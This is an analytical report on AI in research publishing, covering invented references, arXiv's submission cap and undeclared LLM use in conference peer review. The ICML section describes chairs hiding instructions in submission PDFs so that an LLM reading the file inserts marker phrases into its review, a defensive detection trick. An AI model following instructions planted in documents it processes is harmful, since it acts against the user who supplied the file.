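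The two studies also define the problem differently. Topaz and colleagues excluded titles that looked like distorted versions of real ones. For example, they counted "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", given for a real paper with a much longer title, as a mistake. Zhao's method tolerates small spelling differences, but a title reworded this heavily might well remain unmatched. If LLMs reword titles more often than people do, such references would add to Zhao's excess.

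The weak point of Zhao's estimate is the assumption that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old level. If authors began to cite more works that the indexes cover poorly, the share of unmatched references would rise even if nobody invented any. The increase of 0.27 percentage points is small compared with the 1.54% of references that had no match before the Google Scholar search. But to explain the increase, ordinary failures would have to have started rising in 2023 in all four repositories, and risen most in papers that show signs of LLM use, which would be quite a coincidence. The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum, and the true rate in biomedical journals is probably closer to Zhao's.

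Audits of computing conferences, in which people checked suspicious references by hand, support the trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. The number with at least one non-existent reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. At the main conference on computing education, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found three such references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The numbers are small, but they come from careful searches for each work, so errors in automatic matching cannot explain them.

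### What harm they do

How much an invented reference matters depends on the sentence it was supposed to support. Neither audit examined those sentences, so nobody knows how many are false, though many are probably true. For example, a model might correctly write that smoking raises the risk of bladder cancer but cite an invented study, and the author could easily find a real source. In other cases, the model may have invented both the claim and the source.

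Researchers could find out at modest cost how often sentences that cite fabricated references lack other support. Specialists could take 400 of these sentences, look for other evidence for each, and do the same for 400 sentences with real references in the same papers. If a fifth of the first group had no support, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Until someone does this, a count of non-existent references measures how carefully authors and journals check references, but is weak evidence of how many false claims are entering the literature.

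A non-existent paper is less dangerous than an invented trial in one respect, because it has no data to add to a pooled analysis. Anyone pooling the evidence on the migraine drug needs the number of patients who improved in each trial, and an invented trial with a full text supplies one. Authors who summarise a field in prose, without extracting data, lack this safeguard. The Lancet audit found fabricated references 57% more often in review articles than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). Topaz told National Business Daily that reviews have longer reference lists and that authors often use AI to summarise so many papers. Doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews, so a false statement there can spread further.

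Citations of real papers that do not support the claim are probably more common, and neither audit could detect them. Greenberg found such citations in research on muscle disease long before LLMs. The reference to bixonimania also led to a page that existed.

Giving models access to search reduces citations of papers that do not exist, but it may increase citations of real sources that do not support the answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studied models that search the web before they answer. The models frequently answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening any of the pages they cited, and most of the citations that did not support the answer came from these cases. Checking that the sources exist would not catch any of these citations.

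Invented references also give credit to the wrong people. On arXiv, their supposed authors were 22.2% less likely than those of real references to match an existing researcher. Those who did match had 68.8% more papers and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references, presumably because a prominent name is a likely next word for an LLM. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. LLMs may have caused that too, and if so they redistribute much more credit through real references, which are far more numerous. But newcomers wrote many of these papers, and they might have cited the best-known names without an LLM's help. Zhao and colleagues matched the comparison papers by date, field and length of reference list, but not by how experienced their authors were.

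Even a citation to a real paper can credit the wrong people. When the 26 models cited a real paper with a working identifier, they got the author list wrong almost half the time, usually by inventing the coauthors. Readers can still find the paper, but the citation leaves out people who did much of the work.

### Can software catch them?

Several free tools now check whether a cited paper exists. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had already checked the references by hand and found that 33 had serious problems, such as an untraceable source or the wrong authors, and 71 were sound.

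| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools miss very few references to nonexistent papers, but they also flag about half of the sound references. The errors came from badly extracted text, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. Databases can also be wrong about a reference that the author got right. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the error was in the publisher's copy of the reference, not in the printed paper.

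False alarms become a much bigger problem when almost all references are real. A third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were bad, compared with perhaps one in 370 in PubMed Central. With RefChecker's error rates, a biomedical paper with 50 references would produce about 25 false alarms, and only about one flag in 200 would point to an invented work. The test covered only three documents, which may have been unusually hard to read, so the tools may do much better elsewhere. But if only one reference in 370 is bad, a tool could flag no more than about one sound reference in 380 for even half of its flags to be right.

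Sakai and colleagues offer a way to reduce the work of checking. Software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 of the conference papers they examined, and a search by hand confirmed a non-existent reference in 295. The search confirmed the problem in 5.45% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of those with four or more. Organisers who investigated only papers with four or more flags would waste little effort, but they would catch just 59 of the 295 papers, because most authors who cite a non-existent work do so only once or twice.

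Journals already use such tools. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, described its practice in an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. Software screens submissions for references that it cannot verify, and editors look into anything suspicious. She said that existing tools cannot reliably recognise the most realistic invented references. Editors reject a manuscript if they find inappropriate invented references, even if they had initially accepted it.

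The check would take less work if authors ran it before submitting, because an author who has read the cited paper can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while an editor has to look for the paper. Topaz and colleagues suggest having the writing software copy the whole reference from a database, so that the model never fills in the authors' names itself. This seems feasible, since even the fully machine-written papers from Google's ScientistTwo contained no invented references.

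Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties for authors who cite a non-existent paper, because the author may have copied the entry in good faith from Google Scholar or a reference manager. That is a fair defence against a charge of fabrication but a weaker one against a charge of carelessness, since the author cannot have read the paper. The organisers of the 2026 ACL conference, one of the three that Sakai's team had audited, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. arXiv has since begun to penalise authors who leave such references unchecked.

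## arXiv's limits on submissions

arXiv, the server that now penalises authors for unchecked references, is the largest preprint server in the world. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991. According to Physics Today, it holds nearly 3 million preprints and receives tens of millions of downloads a month. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month, because its moderators could not keep up.

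Researchers post on arXiv mainly for speed. Journal review can take months, while arXiv normally announces a new paper within days and emails the announcement to people who follow the subject. The posting date also helps show who had a result first. If a paper waits three weeks for a moderator, a rival may claim the result in the meantime.

The moderators who screen the papers are volunteers with advanced degrees in the fields they cover. Ginsparg told Singh (2025), an ethnographer of science, that an experienced moderator could often do a "one look approximation to peer review", a quick scan for signs that an author didn't know the field. For example, a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong would usually fail this scan because its author had ignored a century of replies to such claims.

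### Twice the papers in two years

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's cap and explained it by citing the growth in submissions. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the second doubling took two years, compared with eight for the first. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

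Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used submission records, without an AI detector, to look for changes in the growth of arXiv submissions, and found two. An AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. The first change, in mid-2022, came before ChatGPT and reflects a boom in AI research. Papers with no computer-science listing kept growing at about 8% a year until late 2025. The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released agents that could write and run code and draft papers with little supervision. From then until September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. Mathematics rose most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

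Differences between fields support the explanation that agents caused the rise, which the timing alone doesn't show. Theorists and experimenters in high-energy physics share conferences and funders, but between 2025 and 2026, annual growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. An agent can help finish a calculation, but it can't make a particle detector collect data faster. The number of single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed-matter physics.

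Mathematics grew fastest, even though the only survey Contaldi had found that mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular coding agent and economists and social scientists the most likely. He suggests that growth depends on how much of a field's research consists of formal reasoning and writing.

### Four new rules in a year

arXiv first acted against review articles. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice posted on 31 October 2025, required authors of review articles and position papers in computer science to get them through peer review at a journal or conference before submitting them. A review article needs no new experiment, so an LLM can write one from papers already online. Many of those arriving were little more than an "annotated bibliography", arXiv complained, according to The Decoder. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) describes the rule as a notable departure from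 arXiv's traditional openness.

Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. Previously an academic email address was enough. Ginsparg had seen how weak that check was when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references, recommended arXiv, and advised registering with an institutional email address.

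In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence includes a reference to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real experimental numbers. After the suspension, arXiv may require the author's next papers, typically three, to be peer-reviewed before it accepts them. It generally holds co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be named on the paper.

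This rule affects only authors who leave obvious traces of AI use. Zhao's team had estimated that almost four in five invented references passed moderation. An author whose model gets the references right can also still submit a paper with no substance.

The cap of 1 October limits everyone to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. A paper counts toward the submitter's monthly limit but not its co-authors'.

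In October arXiv nevertheless received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but one month of data isn't enough to show whether the cap works, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Year-on-year growth in mathematics had climbed from 46% in July to 108% in September, so the October total might have been much higher without the cap.

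The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap is working, because the cap doesn't limit how many people submit. If 21,076 people had each submitted two papers, they would have produced October's total without breaking the rule. Moderators could still be better off if fewer papers came from the most prolific submitters. To find out, arXiv would have to compare rejections, delays and support tickets over several months.

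### More papers, and prose that no longer helps

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, including Ginsparg, (2025) measured how individual authors' output changed when they began to use LLMs. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2018 to June 2024. To build a detector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as using LLMs from the first abstract that crossed the detector's threshold.

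After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar non-adopters, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains reached 89% among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The effort of writing in a second language may have been holding many researchers back.

These percentages may well be too high. Contaldi describes a criticism of how Kusumegi's team dated LLM adoption. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of abstracts that people wrote unaided. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 5% chance of a false flag, while one who posts four has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one. False adoption dates therefore tend to fall in productive months, and output appears to jump even if the author never used an LLM. Critics of the study found a positive effect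 even with placebo adoption dates.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption date may depend on productivity and do not claim to have shown causation. Contaldi's totals are another reason for doubt. Submissions outside computer science did not rise above the old trend before late 2025, though they should have if many authors in those fields had increased their output by a third.

The study's other main finding is that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they used whether the paper had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to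 the ICLR 2024 conference.

This result doesn't depend on when authors adopted LLMs, so the criticism of the dating doesn't affect it. Some reviewers may dislike chatbot prose and mark down good research written in it. But the old link between elaborate writing and good work had a plausible cause. A researcher who could describe a difficult problem precisely had probably spent a long time on it, whereas a model can now write that description for someone who hasn't.

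Moderators probably relied on such signals more than reviewers did, because they read so little of each paper. Those who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day now see abstracts that look reasonable even when the paper makes no sense. Ginsparg said that readers often notice the faults only when they try to follow the logic and find huge steps missing. Skimming September's submissions at two minutes each would take moderators about 1,350 hours, and spending twenty minutes on each would take about 13,500. Ginsparg has been developing filters that use features such as unusual text density to flag papers that need a closer look.

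### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that moderation and peer review always depended on the effort of writing a plausible paper. Few people would spend months on a paper with nothing in it, so the effort kept many bad papers away. AI has removed much of that effort, but every reader who checks a paper still has to identify its claims, find the evidence for each and work out the unstated assumptions for themselves.

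Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using weaker models as long as employers and journals reward plausible papers. Ma also argues that a better writing model lets one person produce many more papers, while each paper still needs its own check. This second reason seems weaker, because anyone can run many copies of an AI checker at once. The difficulty for now is that AI checkers miss many serious errors.

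Even a good checker might not reduce the human workload. In the model of *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), people submit a paper if the expected benefit of reaching a human reviewer exceeds the effort of producing it. If AI took over a third of the human work on each paper but submissions rose by more than half, reviewers would have more to do. Papers that are technically correct but contribute little cause the most trouble because checking for errors doesn't remove them, and they do harm even if nobody believes anything false as a result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) warns that large numbers of adequate papers could make it harder to find important results and to establish priority and consensus.

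Several proposals would shift some of the work back to authors. Ma wants authors to supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that connects every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could then examine one claim without reconstructing the whole argument. The idea comes from mathematics, where people who formalise a long proof in Lean first split it into small statements. Lean can check each statement, but no software can verify with the same certainty that a migraine trial supports its conclusion. Ma concedes that someone could generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, and has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers any time.

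*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) explains how a cap leads authors to screen their own work. An author with five manuscripts who may submit only two has to leave three out, and usually knows which are the weakest. The server doesn't have to judge quality, detect AI or charge a fee. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July 2026 after its submissions tripled in a year. *The Accounting Review* allows eight first-round submissions per author in 24 months, and ICLR has announced limits for 2027.

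arXiv counts a paper only toward its submitter's cap, so coauthors can use one another's allowances, contrary to what the argument assumes. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap by having different members submit. A mathematician who works alone cannot do this and has to choose which papers to submit.

### The case against the cap

Avasthi (2026), a cell biologist and advocate of preprints, argues that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may go from question to result in days. Avasthi regards this as human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results. If AI keeps speeding up such work, the public record will fall further behind each month, and the fastest honest researchers will reach arXiv's limit first.

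The cap also applies regardless of quality. A researcher who works alone and finishes three good papers after two years has to hold one back, while someone who writes two worthless papers a month can submit both. Since rejections count, a moderator who rejects a paper by mistake uses up half the author's monthly allowance. Authors may therefore keep unusual work to themselves, along with the null results and small findings that journals don't want and that Avasthi thinks preprint servers exist to share.

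Avasthi adds that the burden falls on the wrong people. A student posting thesis chapters probably can't rotate submitters the way a paper mill can. The limit is also the same in every field, although growth in submissions varied. Quantitative biology had 3% fewer submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, by Contaldi's count, which leaves out papers also listed under computer science.

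arXiv replies that the old system was unfair too. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. On this view, the queue was already rationing good work, and the cap rations it more fairly. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi would have preferred better tools to a cap, but Sigurðsson says that testing them and putting them into service takes a lot of work, and that they soon become outdated as models change and authors react.

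The strength of Dietterich's reply depends on who is submitting the papers. In mathematics, Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth to there being more authors. The average number of authors per paper also fell from 2.33 to 2.09, which accounts for about 15% of the growth by the same method. That leaves less than a fifth for authors who appeared on more papers each, and a cap on individuals could reduce only that part. But a few people could take up much of the moderators' time without causing much of the growth. arXiv could settle this by publishing rejections and moderation time per submitter.

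Avasthi instead proposes giving priority to papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories, and making the others wait for a closer look. Honest researchers already have these records, and inventing them for thousands of papers would be hard. This could work well against fabricated experiments, but it would do little about the formulaic NHANES papers, which use real data. Pure mathematicians also have no raw data to link to.

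The 2025 rule on review articles faces a different objection. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a question on which AI systems are wrong. A share s of papers repeats the AI's answer, careful authors reach the right answer with probability q, and AI reviewers accept a paper that contradicts the AI with probability r. A summary that follows the majority of accepted papers is then right only if

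s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

If careful authors are right 90% of the time and a server posts everything (r = 1), the summary stays correct until 44% of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, that limit drops to 26%. A server that requires peer review before posting therefore inherits the reviewers' bias. For now this is a weak argument against arXiv's rule, because the rule covers only review articles and position papers in one field, and arXiv still posts research papers without peer review.

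### Asking authors to disclose AI use

Most journals use a milder measure than a cap, requiring authors to disclose AI use. arXiv also requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy by January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI. Signs of AI writing increased just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

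That comparison is an odd test of disclosure rules, since nearly all of these journals allow AI for writing and editing, and their policies are therefore unlikely to stop it. The study also lacked data on when journals adopted their policies, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed help from AI with the writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The search covered only methods and acknowledgements sections, so it missed disclosures made to the editor in a cover letter or an online form, which readers never see.

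He and Bu think that policies may be leading some authors to disclose, but their data offer little support for this. Two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals that had a policy, about what one would expect if policies made no difference, since 70% of the journals had one. With only 76 papers, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

Authors have good reason not to disclose AI use. Some don't know whether using AI to correct their grammar counts, and others fear that reviewers will judge a paper more harshly if they know AI was used. An author who doesn't disclose it runs little risk, because statistical methods cannot prove AI use in a single paper.

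## Reviewers' undeclared use of AI at ICLR and ICML 2026

Reviewers also use AI without saying so. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers use AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). IOP Publishing found 32% in a survey of physical scientists that year, and it cites a 2024 Wiley survey in which 12% reported such use. The growing popularity of AI probably explains part of the difference. These percentages don't measure how much reviewers delegate, because someone who had a chatbot correct a few sentences counts the same as someone who had it write the whole review.

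Two machine-learning conferences provide more detailed evidence. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could scan them for signs of AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI for some reviewers, allowed limited use for others, and caught several hundred people breaking the ban.

### Authors who have to review

A large conference needs tens of thousands of reviews within weeks, so it requires its authors to review papers, whereas the few specialists a journal editor invites can decline. ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023. Its reciprocal reviewing rule required each team of authors to nominate one member as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers generally had to review too. ICML asked that reviewers have the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a main author. It aimed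 to give each reviewer five or six papers and allowed nobody a lighter load. Area chairs, who are more senior researchers, oversee the reviews and recommend decisions.

Reciprocal reviewing makes the number of reviewers grow with the number of papers, but it doesn't give new reviewers expertise. ICLR calculated that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. The rule also brings in people who might otherwise have declined to review. A chatbot can draft a plausible review in minutes, and the paper's authors don't know who submitted it.

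### One in five reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned that having an LLM write a whole review could violate its code of ethics, because the review might contain false statements and the reviewer might expose a confidential manuscript. ICLR could reject all of the reviewer's own papers for a violation.

In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of reviews of his papers because they were unusually wordy and requested non-standard statistical analyses. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan ICLR for AI-generated text. The head of Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, replied the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025)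 reported that the company's software had classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and had detected some AI involvement in over half of all reviews.

The software sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. To estimate its error rate, Pangram ran it on ICLR 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. The software classified none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. NeurIPS, which used a Pangram detector on papers, reports that internal and external audits found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the software would wrongly flag only about 76 of the 75,800 reviews, so mistakes about purely human writing cannot explain the result.

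Reviews that people wrote and then polished with an LLM are a more likely source of error, and the 2022 reviews could not have included any. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classified such polished reviews as LLM-written. Pangram's five categories are meant to separate polished reviews from LLM-written ones, but only the reviewers know how they wrote their reviews. The 21% figure is therefore good evidence that LLMs produced much of the wording, but weaker evidence that they made the judgements.

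Emi argues that reviewers used AI for more than rephrasing their own opinions, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and rephrasing alone would have left the average scores the same. But reviewers in a hurry may be both more generous and more likely to use a chatbot, which could explain the higher scores even if the reviewers chose them themselves.

Emi also urges conferences to adopt AI detection, which Pangram sells. Academic researchers with other detectors have found similar levels. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a single LLM. It classified none of the ICLR reviews they sampled for 2023 as AI-generated, 7% of those for 2024 and 20% of those for 2025. The 20% appears to refer to the conference a year before the one Pangram scanned, so the two results agree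 less closely than they seem to. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. Shen and Wang warn that their detector may not work as well on reviews by other LLMs.

ICLR responded on 19 November that it would use detectors only to select papers and reviews for people to check. It threatened to reject the papers of reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references. The organisers then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could consider this when they reported poor reviews.

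In a retrospective, ICLR said it had not wanted to punish reviewers who used an LLM for the writing but whose judgements were sound. It said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews. It reported desk rejections for references to non-existent papers, but none for AI-written reviews. This approach avoids punishing people for a detector's mistake, but a fluent review with no false statements could get through even if the reviewer had never opened the paper.

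### ICML's two policies and its marked PDFs

ICML banned LLMs in reviewing in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chairs asked past reviewers what they wanted for 2026. In one survey with 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use LLMs, so the chairs adopted two policies.

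The conservative policy banned LLMs, apart from incidental use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text. Under ICML's full rules, reviewers could not ask it for a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors. Authors could insist on the ban for their paper if they were willing to follow it as reviewers, and they did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. The chairs did not impose the ban on any reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

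To enforce the ban, the chairs hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. A person reading the paper would not see it, but an LLM given the file could read it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the chairs had drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, and three colleagues devised the method.

An honest reviewer could easily use some phrases from the list, but is very unlikely to use the two drawn for that paper. Suppose a review contains ten phrases from the list by coincidence. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is 10/170,000 × 9/169,999, or about three in a billion. If all of the roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten such phrases, the chance of at least one false match would be about one in 4,000. The chairs put the chance of wrongly flagging any review under the ban at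 one in 10,000. ICML's test hardly depends on style, because the chairs themselves chose the phrases at random, whereas Pangram's software infers from the style of a text whether an LLM wrote it. Someone also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

The chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* in March 2026 that they had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers for violating the ban on LLM use. They deleted these reviews. Of the flagged reviewers, 398 were the nominated reciprocal reviewers for 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, and the chairs desk-rejected those papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under review. The chairs also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because they found LLM use in more than half of each person's reviews.

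These numbers are a lower bound. The marks detect only reviewers who give the PDF to an LLM and copy its answer without removing the phrases. Most of the leading models the chairs tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The trick was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, so reviewers who had heard of it could avoid it.

Kim and colleagues sent reviewers and area chairs an anonymous survey after the conference and received 1,486 replies. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Pangram's software classified only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, which suggests even more use. Some reviewers may not have admitted using an LLM, and others may have used a grammar checker, which the policy allowed, without realising that it ran on one. Of the reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported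 doing something it prohibited. Reviewers who broke the rules often cited workload or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

### Rejecting a paper for its author's review

The 497 rejections were unrelated to the quality of the papers. The chairs' main defence is that the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and ICML had warned that violations could lead to the rejection of their own papers. Reciprocal reviewing is also a fair exchange, in which other people review a paper because one of its authors has promised to review theirs. An author who passes that work to a chatbot breaks that promise.

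This is a better reason to penalise the reviewer than to penalise the coauthors. ICML had more than three authors for every paper, so most of the people who lost a paper had probably broken no rule. A student may have lost months because a colleague copied a review from a chatbot. Barring the reviewer from submitting to the next conference would at least have spared the coauthors at the current one, but coauthors would then have less reason to nominate a reliable reviewer.

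The penalty was also uneven. A reciprocal reviewer lost a paper whether they pasted in one LLM-written review or did so for every review. Someone who had an LLM judge all the papers but put its opinions in their own words lost nothing. A graded penalty would have distinguished one pasted review from many, but no hidden mark can reveal LLM opinions that a reviewer has reworded. The damage to science is probably small, because the authors could submit the same work elsewhere.

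### Effects on scores and decisions

Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied whether AI-assisted reviews change which papers a conference accepts. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024. After subtracting its 1.7% false-positive rate, measured on reviews written before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. The estimate is a minimum because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. Almost half of the submissions received at least one AI-assisted review.

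One comparison paired reviews of the same paper to separate the effect of AI assistance on scores from differences between papers. The AI-assisted review's score was on average 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher one 53.4% of the time.

They then estimated the effect on acceptance by matching papers. For example, they might pair a paper that had human scores of 5 and 6 and one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was larger for borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted 73.6% of borderline papers with only human reviews, and the rate was 4.9 points higher for those with an AI-assisted review. If AI caused the difference,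 it changed the outcome for about one in 20 of the borderline papers with such a review. Ordinary disagreement between reviewers has a much larger effect, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed.

These comparisons control for differences between papers but not between reviewers. If generous or inexperienced reviewers use AI more often, reviews written with AI would have higher scores even if the AI did not affect scoring.

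*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored papers without signs of AI 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent preference for AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers took paper quality into account, because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

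They also had LLMs write entire reviews, which gave good and bad papers nearly the same scores. Real reviewers who used LLMs were much less lenient than the LLMs alone, which suggests that many still exercised some judgement.

ICML's experiment avoids the problem of differences between reviewers because the chairs randomly assigned the two policies among some of the reviewers and papers for which either policy was acceptable. Kim and colleagues, who include several of those chairs, found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

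The experiment tested the policies, and many reviewers did not follow them. By Pangram's estimate, 63.0% of reviews under the permissive policy and 47.8% of those under the ban were not fully human-written, a gap of only 15 percentage points. If AI involvement raised scores by 0.14 points, as at ICLR 2024, that gap would change the average score by only about 0.02 points. The gap was much wider in reviewers' own answers, where 91.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using an LLM. But the most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper, which need not affect the score. The experiment is good evidence that the choice between these two policies hardly affected decisions, but it shows little about reviews written entirely by an LLM.

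NeurIPS designed a more direct test for its 2026 conference. Reviewers who agree to take part work under different conditions, two of which involve an LLM. The organisers log everything these reviewers ask the LLM. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewers produced them.

### What an undeclared review costs

If a reviewer reads the paper, forms an opinion and then asks an LLM to improve the review's English, the authors lose very little. In ICML's surveys, about 40% of respondents said that without an LLM to help with the writing, they would find reviewing harder and might stop.

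When a reviewer lets an LLM decide, the paper loses an expert judgement without the area chair knowing. If each ICLR paper had four reviews and the 21% of reviews that Pangram flagged as fully AI-generated were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one such review (1 − 0.79⁴), and about 20% would have two or more. Two reviews from the same model are likely to share its mistakes, so the area chair learns less from their agreement than from agreement between two people. Authors also learn less from an AI-generated review, since many have probably asked a chatbot to criticise their paper before submitting it.

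The loss is smaller if the human review would have been careless anyway. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. An LLM may write a better review than a tired reviewer would. Some conferences now commission AI reviews openly, so area chairs can treat them as AI reviews. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, points out that checking whether an AI review is right takes as much work as reviewing the paper. An area chair who believes a person has already done that work has no reason to repeat it.

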